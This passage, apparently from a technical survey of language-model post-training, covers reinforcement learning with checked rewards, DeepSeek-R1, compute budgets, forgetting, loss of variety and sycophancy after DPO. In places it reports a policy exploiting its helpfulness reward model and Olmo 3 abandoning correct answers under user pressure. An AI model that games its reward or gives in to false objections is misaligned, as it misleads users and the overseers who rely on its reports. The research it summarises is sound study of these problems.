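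In long tasks, greater reliability can create an ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it can now complete a task that it could not complete in practice before. The questions that Zhai's agent became able to answer may be a small example, since the starting model could do the separate searches but often failed to connect them.

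Li and Liu describe such tasks as lying behind a barrier, because a model has to get through a series of unlikely steps before it can succeed. They think reinforcement learning can help models cross it when combined with search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. Rewarding only the final result may not be enough. For example, in Qu's *Primitives and Paths*, two models that had mastered both operations separately learned nothing from reinforcement learning on sequences that mixed them.

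Li and Liu also warn that comparisons between reinforcement learning and SFT, such as Zhai's, can confuse the training method with the source of the data. Zhai's SFT examples followed a fixed template built from the dataset's annotations. The model trained on them tried about 15 distinct search sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. SFT on the model's own successful searches might have preserved more variety. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning did better than SFT on these examples, but not that it would do better than SFT on other data.

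The number of attempts it is reasonable to allow depends on whether the user can check the answers. A programmer with good unit tests can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes, so pass@256 measures a useful ability, though it takes 256 times as much computation as a single attempt. Someone who asks for medical advice usually reads one answer and has no quick way to check it. For that person, a model that is right 1% of the time does not have the ability in any useful sense, and raising that to 90% is as valuable as teaching it something new.

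Pass@k can also underestimate what a model could do with many attempts. In one of Databricks' tests, KARL answered each question five times, then read its answers and wrote a final one, searching again if needed. In 23.7% of cases, the final answer was better than any of the first five.

None of the pass@k results described here come from training on preferences. Most of the requests that labellers judge, such as explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old, have no single correct answer to count. Li and Liu suggest that a pretrained model already produces much of instruction following, formatting and style readily. If so, preference training only has to make that behaviour consistent. GPT-4's exam averages fit this view, but they are weak evidence by themselves. There could be an exception when a stronger model wrote the preferred answers in the preference pairs. Yue and colleagues found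 that training a model on a stronger model's reasoning increased the range of problems it could solve, and DPO on such pairs might do the same.

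## When reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run used 1.6% as much compute as the pretraining of GPT-3. Some developers now use more than a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and at least one has put more compute into post-training than went into pretraining the base model. Post-training is therefore no longer always a small final stage, though preference optimisation may still be one.

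RLVR can grow in this way because a program's checks stay reliable and easy to run however long training lasts, while a reward model needs new comparisons as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Developers also need tasks whose solutions can be checked, and language models can write many of these. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its open models, gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The plan must never repeat a hotel, restaurant or attraction, and its price limits depend on what the second night's hotel costs. Finding such a plan means searching through many combinations, but a program can check a finished one quickly. To create these tasks, a model collected data, wrote tools for querying it, and proposed a simple problem along with one program to solve it and another to check the solution. It then made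 the problem harder in steps. DeepSeek kept only the 4,417 tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A model has nothing to learn from a task it never solves, so the supply of useful tasks is large but limited.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT or preference data. The base model had 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They used a short template to prompt it to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, and the other half was for using the markers. A program checked correctness by comparing the answer with the known one or running it against test cases. In each of 10,400 updates, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO made the better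 answers in each group more likely.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, up from 15.6% at the start of training. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The base model's pretraining data ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME, so it may have included reworded versions of some problems. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition that took place after the data ended. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base model, scored 43.2% on that competition.

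R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, then became frequent after about 8,000 updates. Guo and colleagues see these changes as the model developing its own ways of reasoning. But they doubled the maximum answer length at update 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so part of the late change came from the higher limit.

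The run had a KL penalty, but $\beta$ was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. Because the reference model kept changing, the penalty could slow the policy's drift but not keep the policy near the base model.

R1-Zero still depended heavily on its base model. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one success, so training on problems of that difficulty would have had correct answers to reinforce from the first update. Guo and colleagues attribute the base model's ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining data, which gave it "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Although R1-Zero had no SFT stage, it had already learned from many worked solutions during pretraining.

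### What developers disclose

Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining the base model and 5,000 for DeepSeek-V3's own post-training. The table compares these figures with later disclosures from DeepSeek and from Cursor, a code editor company that trains its own coding models, called Composer.

| Model | Size relative to pretraining | What the figure covers |
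|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU-hours for all post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.8% | GPU-hours for reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5% | GPU-hours for R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 itself |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 10% | Cost of reinforcement learning or of all post-training |
| Composer 1.5 | More than 100% | Compute for all post-training |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Compute for further training and reinforcement learning |

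The fourth row is ambiguous because *DeepSeek-V3.2* applies the figure to post-training in its introduction and to reinforcement learning in its results. If the figure is relative to the 2.664 million GPU-hours above, it amounts to at least 266,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times what DeepSeek-V3's post-training took. DeepSeek attributes the model's gains in reasoning to the larger compute budget, mainly because performance rose as the budget did.

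Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from Composer 1 while keeping the same pretrained model. If nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, Composer 1 must already have used at least about 5% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the open model Kimi K2.5, Cursor reports that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". That is about 570% of the pretraining compute, assuming the other 15% was Kimi's pretraining. The additional training may include more next-token training on code, so reinforcement learning alone could be much less than 85%.

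Reinforcement learning usually takes a larger share of the GPU-hours than of the compute, measured in arithmetic operations, because it generates answers one token at a time, which uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining does. Most frontier developers don't publish either share, and the few disclosed figures may not be typical.

### Dividing a budget

None of these disclosures shows how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute. Finding out would mean training many models with different splits, which is far too expensive at full scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with small chess-playing models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

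Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens. In pretraining, they learned to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. SFT then taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. After that, they learned to solve chess puzzles through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The team took four sizes of model, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, stopped pretraining at different points, and trained each version further with reinforcement learning, which made 36 combinations.

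A simple formula fitted the results on puzzles of medium difficulty:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}$$

$R$ is the success rate on a single attempt, $L$ the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the number of arithmetic operations spent on reinforcement learning. When $C_{\text{RL}}$ is $10^{20}$, the second term is zero, so $R$ equals $f(L)$. Each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$ adds $g$ to $R$.

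Pretraining affected both terms. Models with a lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and performance strengthened with more reinforcement learning, from −0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations to −0.99 at $10^{20}$. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster, as $g$ rose roughly with the logarithm of $T$. Model size had a weaker effect on the rate of improvement.

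With a small total budget, spending nearly all of it on pretraining worked best, because starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for a weaker starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

A short calculation shows what these shares imply. Suppose that ten times as much pretraining would add $a$ points to the final success rate, and ten times as much reinforcement learning would add $g$ points. The split is best when moving a little compute from one stage to the other changes nothing, which happens when the share for reinforcement learning is

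$$\frac{g}{a+g}$$

A share of 5% is therefore right when a tenfold increase in pretraining helps 19 times as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and 32% is right when it helps about twice as much. Even at the largest of these budgets, a tenfold increase in pretraining still helped more. Its advantage had shrunk because additional pretraining brings diminishing gains and also makes reinforcement learning more productive.

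The result depends on how many attempts the model gets at each puzzle. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, so more pretraining was often the better use of compute. This pattern is behind the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Shen and colleagues were able to examine it move by move. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely.

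### How far the chess results extend

Shen and colleagues used their formula to estimate the best split for models of up to 2 billion parameters and budgets of up to $10^{21}$ operations. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% at the budget where a model with 50 million parameters becomes the best choice, and rose to 28% at the budget where a model with 680 million parameters does. GPT-3's pretraining took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, 300 times the largest of these budgets, and current models take far more. The formula must also eventually fail, because a success rate cannot keep rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase. It already fitted poorly on easy puzzles, where the stronger models solved nearly all of them.

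Chess differs from language in ways that probably affect how compute should be split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A chess model needs no knowledge of the world and chooses from 81 tokens, and each puzzle has one correct solution. A language model has much more to learn from pretraining, which suggests a smaller share for reinforcement learning, but a developer who cares only about a narrow skill such as coding may want a larger share.

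The team also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text and applied reinforcement learning to versions taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining improved faster. These results support the general form of the relationship, but the experiment did not measure the best split for language.

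Cursor's figures are consistent with the chess results, even though its shares of compute for reinforcement learning are far higher than 28%. The company built Composer 2.5 on a model that someone else had pretrained and released. It did not have to split one compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it could continue reinforcement learning for as long as the gains seemed worth the extra compute.

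### When reinforcement learning adds most, and what mid-training does

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on which problems it trains on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using models of 100 million parameters and computer-generated word problems. The number of arithmetic operations set a problem's difficulty, and a template supplied its story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

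The models learned from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on one attempt, but not the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. On harder problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, consistently increased the share solved within 128 attempts, by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded. Training on easier or much harder problems was less effective.

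Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Studies that found no new abilities mostly used school and competition mathematics, which pretraining covers well, while those that found some often used tasks that pretraining had barely covered. They advise training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and choosing new ones as it improves.

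Another experiment varied how much of a second kind of story the model saw in pretraining, using simple examples with only two operations each. When these examples made up none of the pretraining data, or 0.1% of it, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve problems with that kind of story. When they made up 1%, or about 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, it worked even for problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning could evidently combine simple skills into longer solutions, but only if the model already had those skills.

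Mid-training can supply missing skills before reinforcement learning begins. Zhang and colleagues trained models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, using next-token training (mid-training), reinforcement learning, or a mixture, at what they estimated to be equal compute. For new problems in that range, using most of the compute for mid-training worked best, and using 20% for reinforcement learning gave the highest success rate on one attempt. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, using 80% for reinforcement learning worked better. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these problems.

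They suggest that mid-training may also explain why Qwen models respond much better to reinforcement learning than Llama models do. In earlier work they cite, Llama models caught up with stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning. If so, some of the success credited to reinforcement learning is due to the next-token training just before it. The evidence from these experiments is limited because the models were tiny and all the problems shared one underlying structure.

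### Where preference optimisation fits now

Training on checked answers left weaknesses in R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and the model won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Guo and colleagues built DeepSeek-R1, the assistant they released alongside R1-Zero, by adding two rounds of SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning that mixed checked tasks with preference rewards.

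For helpfulness, the preference rewards came from a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3. For safety, they came from a model trained on 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates. When the policy trained on them for longer, it began to exploit the helpfulness model, and its score from that model kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell.

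This final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1% to 87.6%, but its AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The preference rewards probably account for much of the AlpacaEval gain, although the stage used both kinds of reward. Some of that gain may also reflect how the team labelled the pairs. DeepSeek-V3 judged them with a prompt in the format of ArenaHard, a benchmark that also relies on a judge model, so training favoured answers that such judges rate highly.

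By December 2025, DeepSeek had changed the order of the stages. For V3.2, it first trained separate specialists from one base model, covering mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, agentic coding, agentic search, writing and general question answering. The specialists then generated training examples for a single final model, a process called distillation. That model was slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. This last stage trained the model on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because training on them one after another can make a model lose what it learned earlier.

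Programs supplied the main rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, a language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. The criteria for the moon-landing prompt might be that the answer describes the landing, gets the facts right and uses words that a six-year-old knows. A cheerful speech that never mentioned the Moon would fail the first criterion. This is not strictly preference optimisation, because the language model scores answers instead of comparing them, but it serves the same purpose.

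Human or AI judgement is still needed to assess qualities such as writing quality, tone, convincing role-play, harmlessness and helpfulness. Some of these can also matter in tasks with checkable answers. For example, DeepSeek trained its search agent on questions with verifiable answers, but also used rubrics to make the answers helpful.

Developers can sometimes turn a preference into a check. To stop R1 mixing languages, Guo and colleagues rewarded it for the proportion of words in the right language. The reward slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model, but they kept it because people found the output easier to read. They left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because their correctness was hard to determine. Later that year, DeepSeek added a reward method designed for proofs to an experimental version of V3.2, and that version reached the gold-medal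 standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

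## What preference optimisation damages and what it leaves in place

Preference training can make a model worse at tasks that no labeller was judging, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. The training can also reduce the variety of the model's answers, teach it unintended habits, and fail to remove some of the behaviour it was meant to stop.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on standard benchmarks as well as on customers' prompts. The table shows their results for the 175-billion-parameter models. In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Translation is scored with BLEU. All prompts included worked examples except those in the last row.

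| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

With RLHF alone, every score fell below GPT-3's, and the translation score fell by a third. Preference optimisation did not cause all of this, since most of the loss in the last row had already appeared after SFT. The comparison is only approximate, because RLHF started from a slightly different SFT model, trained for fewer passes over the demonstrations and also on some pretraining text.

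To repair the damage, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

This is the pretraining objective, applied to texts $z$ from the original pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. A single value of $\gamma$ worked for every size of model. Adding this term restored most of the performance the models had lost on prompts containing examples, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. It helped little on DROP without examples, and it roughly doubled the training time. Training the smallest model for twice as long lowered its scores on DROP and SQuAD from above GPT-3's to just below them.

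A stronger KL penalty, a simpler remedy that also holds the model near its starting point, did not fully restore performance on SQuAD and DROP. This was tested on the smallest model with GPT-3 itself as the reference. Even 100 times the usual value of $\beta$ was not enough, and the score from the reward model fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 when it writes a story and still get worse at French, because the same parameters serve both tasks. Pretraining text contains French, so it trains the model directly on what it might otherwise lose.

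Newer measurements of the tax depend heavily on the test used. *MAPES* (2026), which introduces a way of training on several values at once, found no large loss on school mathematics or difficult science questions with either its own method or existing ones. It adds that two tests cannot show that reasoning is intact, and that one large gain came partly from better formatting of answers. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) suggests that benchmarks can hide damage. Across 13 DPO settings for Llama 2 7B, the more clearly a model separated preferred from rejected answers, the worse it did on a set of logic tests, with a correlation of −0.91. In Mistral 7B, the setting with the best score on school mathematics did poorly on the logic tests. Both models are older, and other logic tests might give different results.

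### Forgetting and whose answers the model learns from

The alignment tax is an example of forgetting, which can follow any kind of further training. Recent experiments suggest that forgetting depends less on the loss function than on where the training answers come from. In on-policy training, such as PPO and GRPO, the model learns from answers it has just generated. SFT usually uses answers from people or other models.

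In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained existing assistants on one task at a time. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The researchers trained them with either SFT on correct answers from a larger model or reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for correct answers. They then measured the change on other tasks, including mathematics and two sets of safety tests. The table gives changes in percentage points.

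| Model | Training task | SFT: that task | SFT: other tasks | RL: that task | RL: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
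| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

To find the cause, the team removed the KL penalty, which made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that does not compare each reward with an average learned less but forgot almost as little. The source of the answers mattered more. Models still forgot a lot when they did SFT on their own correct answers, written once before training began, but forgot little or nothing when they wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

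Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar result with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and offered an explanation. There are usually many ways to do a new task well. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution near the starting model, while SFT pulls the model towards the supplied answers, however far away they are. In their language experiments, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task alone, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition task, they calculated the set of correct labels that required the least movement from the starting model. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

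This is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, where a much stronger KL penalty did not prevent the loss. One difference is that Shenfeld and colleagues average the KL divergence over the starting model's answers, whereas the RLHF penalty averages it over the trained policy's answers, so the penalty can miss old answers that the policy has stopped giving. The law may also be less general than it seems, since Chen, Razin and colleagues found that it did not always hold in their experiments.

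Training a model on its own answers does not always prevent forgetting either. PPO trained InstructGPT on its own answers, and the model still became much worse at translation. The recent experiments based rewards on checking the answers, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a reward model supplies the score. DPO resembles SFT in that it usually learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models.

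Forgetting in widely used models is milder than in these experiments. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from. Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others has the same average. The study instead counted the questions that each model answered correctly before this training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Turning a base model into an assistant caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of culture and general knowledge, and improved mathematics. Larger models forgot less.

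Harmon and colleagues did not separate SFT from reinforcement learning in models trained on written reasoning, because the two showed similar patterns. This qualifies the other results, though the settings differ. Developers train assistants on a broad mixture of tasks, while the experiments used a single narrow task, which gives SFT more opportunity to overwrite other abilities.

Replaying earlier material helps with supervised fine-tuning, as it did with InstructGPT. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a series of tasks, and its scores on the earlier ones fell by an average of 13.9 points. Mixing in some of the model's own outputs reduced the drop to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.7 points with 10%.

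A model that gives a wrong answer after training may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues point out that their measure also counts facts that the model still stores but no longer produces when asked.

### Loss of variety

Many stories by language models share the same few names and settings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern, the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

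Some of the narrowing comes from preference optimisation itself. The same paper summarises a study by Liu, in which SFT preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. After alignment, between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all had essentially the same meaning. Many of those questions have one correct answer, so some of this agreement is desirable, which makes the contrast between SFT and DPO better evidence of a loss than the percentages.

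Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the loss of variety in a model's answers to the preference labels. People tend to favour familiar text, an effect well known in cognitive psychology, so a labeller's choice depends partly on how typical an answer is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that labellers tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. More labels would not solve this, because a reward model that predicted labellers perfectly would reproduce their bias.

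The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how such a bias narrows a model's answers. Suppose labellers score an answer by its quality $r$ plus a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for being typical. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two equally good answers keep the odds that the reference model gave them unless the bonus is added, in which case the exponent favours whichever was already more common. Suppose labellers consider two explanations of the moon landing equally good, and the reference model gives the rocket story 60% of the time and the astronaut's diary 40% of the time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the rocket story rises to 69%. If $\beta$ is only 0.02, the exponent is 6 and the rocket story rises to 92%.

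Other researchers blame the objective. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work arguing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can only target a distribution with a single peak. That is too strong, since two answers with exactly the same score would both survive, but reward models rarely give exact ties. The two explanations are compatible, because labellers' bias determines which answers get a small lead and a weak penalty turns that lead into a large one.

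*Verbalized Sampling* also offers a remedy that needs no training: prompting the model for several possible answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer. This restores variety, which suggests that the model can still produce the less typical answers and has only stopped giving them by default.

### Sycophantic agreement after DPO

Preference training can also introduce faults such as excessive hedging. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about what a model can know.

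After DPO, Olmo 3 more often abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and this change had no such visible cause. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested models on 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that they all answered correctly at first. The user then made one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. RLVR left the rate about the same.

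Nearly half of the preference data consisted of strong-and-weak pairs, in which an answer from Qwen3 32B was preferred to one from Qwen3 0.6B without any judging. Almost all the rest came from a larger pool of models, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Blank and colleagues repeated DPO with each kind of data. The strong-and-weak pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while the judged pairs produced less than half of the original increase. When the team swapped the labels in the strong-and-weak pairs, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

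The explanation lies in what DPO learns from such pairs. The score that best explains their labels is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{strong}}(y)}{p_{\text{weak}}(y)}$$

Training therefore increases whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one, whether or not it is desirable. The strong model is better at mathematics, but it also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the weak one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates of giving in for the two models in each pair explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' own rates.

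The Olmo 3 data does not fit the simpler theory that labellers reward agreement, so a reward model learns that agreeing is good. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user's view about equally often. When just one of the two endorsed a false claim, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

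The team removed the 60,000 examples that seemed most closely related to the change in behaviour, but this did not reduce the change. The full effect required at least 75,000 randomly chosen strong-and-weak pairs, which suggests that each pair contributes very little.

SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO. Most of the increase therefore comes from the contrast. Results from Tülu 3 support this. Its original DPO stage, which used judged pairs from many models, slightly lowered the rate, but replacing those answers with strong-and-weak pairs more than doubled it. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing pairs of models that are about equally sycophantic. Using a judge and a large pool of models can approximate this. They tested only models of 7 to 8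 billion parameters and only this kind of conversation, so other forms of flattery may have other causes.

### Whether unwanted behaviour is removed

The best policy under the RLHF objective can make an unwanted answer extremely rare, but never impossible if the reference model could give it.

Training made InstructGPT follow instructions more closely but did not remove its ability to write offensive text. Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT and GPT-3 the openings of texts to continue and measured the toxicity of the continuations with an automatic tool. With no further instruction, the largest versions of the two models scored almost the same, at 0.234 for InstructGPT and 0.231 for GPT-3. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language (0.196 against 0.233) and much higher when it asked for biased language (0.400 against 0.285).

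Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a model to see what DPO had changed. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model whose layers each contain a block that adds

$$\sum_i f(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

to the network's internal state $h$. Each $v_i$ is a direction that makes certain words more likely. Its partner $k_i$ determines when this happens: the better $h$ matches $k_i$, the more of $v_i$ the block adds. The function $f$ reduces poor matches to almost nothing.

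To find the directions that promote toxic language, the team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states, and it recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 directions $v_i$ most similar to the classifier's direction. Many of these promoted particular kinds of insult or obscenity. Subtracting a single one from the model's final state made its text less toxic, which confirmed that these directions affected the output.

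Next, the team trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, stopping after about 6,000 pairs. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Its ability to predict ordinary text got only slightly worse.

The toxic directions were still in the trained model. Every group of its parameters was almost identical to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Many small changes across the layers had shifted the internal state $h$, so that it matched the toxic $k_i$ less well and the block added less of the toxic $v_i$. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the ability to write toxic text, and they showed that they could return the model to its old behaviour.

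Any light fine-tuning leaves most parameters nearly unchanged, so the similarity alone is not surprising. The stronger evidence is that the same directions remained but the model used them less. However, GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and the study covered only one behaviour and one method.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a comparable pattern in larger models in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*. They switched off one component at a time and measured whether the preferred behaviour became more or less likely. The tasks were answering from a supplied document instead of from memory, writing positive film reviews and summarising posts. For the same prompt, some components pushed towards the preferred behaviour and others pushed against it. DPO rearranged these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but some persisted. Sometimes changing a single component reversed the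 outcome.

The team also kept all the model's original parameters fixed and trained small controls that adjusted its internal state as it ran. These controls had between 256 and 16,384 parameters and gave results comparable to DPO's on the same three tasks. Switching them off restored the original model. This supports the view that preference training often changes which of its existing abilities a model uses. It does not show that DPO always works this way, especially when the preferred answers contain something new to the model.

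Removing everything a model has learned about toxic language is not always desirable. A model that helps moderate a forum has to recognise insults, and Ouyang and colleagues note that toxic examples can help train a program to detect toxic text.

### When making a behaviour rare is enough

For most purposes, people care about what a model does, so a behaviour that almost never appears may be as good as absent. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in a million answers. Someone who asked it 20 questions a day for 50 years would have about a 31% chance of seeing one. If the bad answer is merely rude, few people would put much effort into reducing the risk further.

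At a rate of one bad answer in a million, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce about 100 bad ones. That may be tolerable if the answers are merely rude, but not if they contain serious errors in medical advice. The rate applies only to prompts like those used to measure it. InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions, so its average toxicity on polite requests would have been a poor guide to what it would write when asked for abuse.

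Suppression is least reliable when training continues, because later fine-tuning can undo safety training, sometimes unintentionally. Developers who train their own model further can repeat their safety tests after each stage and restore any safety behaviour that has weakened. Using reinforcement learning on the model's own answers may also help. Chen, Razin and colleagues measured forgetting on a set of tasks that included two safety tests, and this method left average performance across the set almost unchanged in five of the six cases in the table.

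Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can train it as they like, and the developer cannot test the results or withdraw the original. How easily further training can bring back a suppressed behaviour then matters more than how rare the behaviour was at release. Developers therefore have a reason to consider changing what a model learns during pretraining, instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards.

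## Bringing preferences into pretraining

Developers usually apply preference optimisation only once a model can write answers worth comparing. But pretraining text already exists, so people or programs can judge it before the model has learned anything. Developers can then remove, mark or rewrite the parts that score badly, or add more text of the kind they want. The model learns from the result by next-token prediction, as usual.

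### Marking good and bad text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with models of 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three separate goals: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal details such as phone numbers, and following the style guide for Python code. For each goal, an automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training text. The scorers were a classifier of toxic comments, a detector of personal details, and a checker for the style rules. These scores are a looser kind of preference than the labels in RLHF, because no labeller compared any answers.

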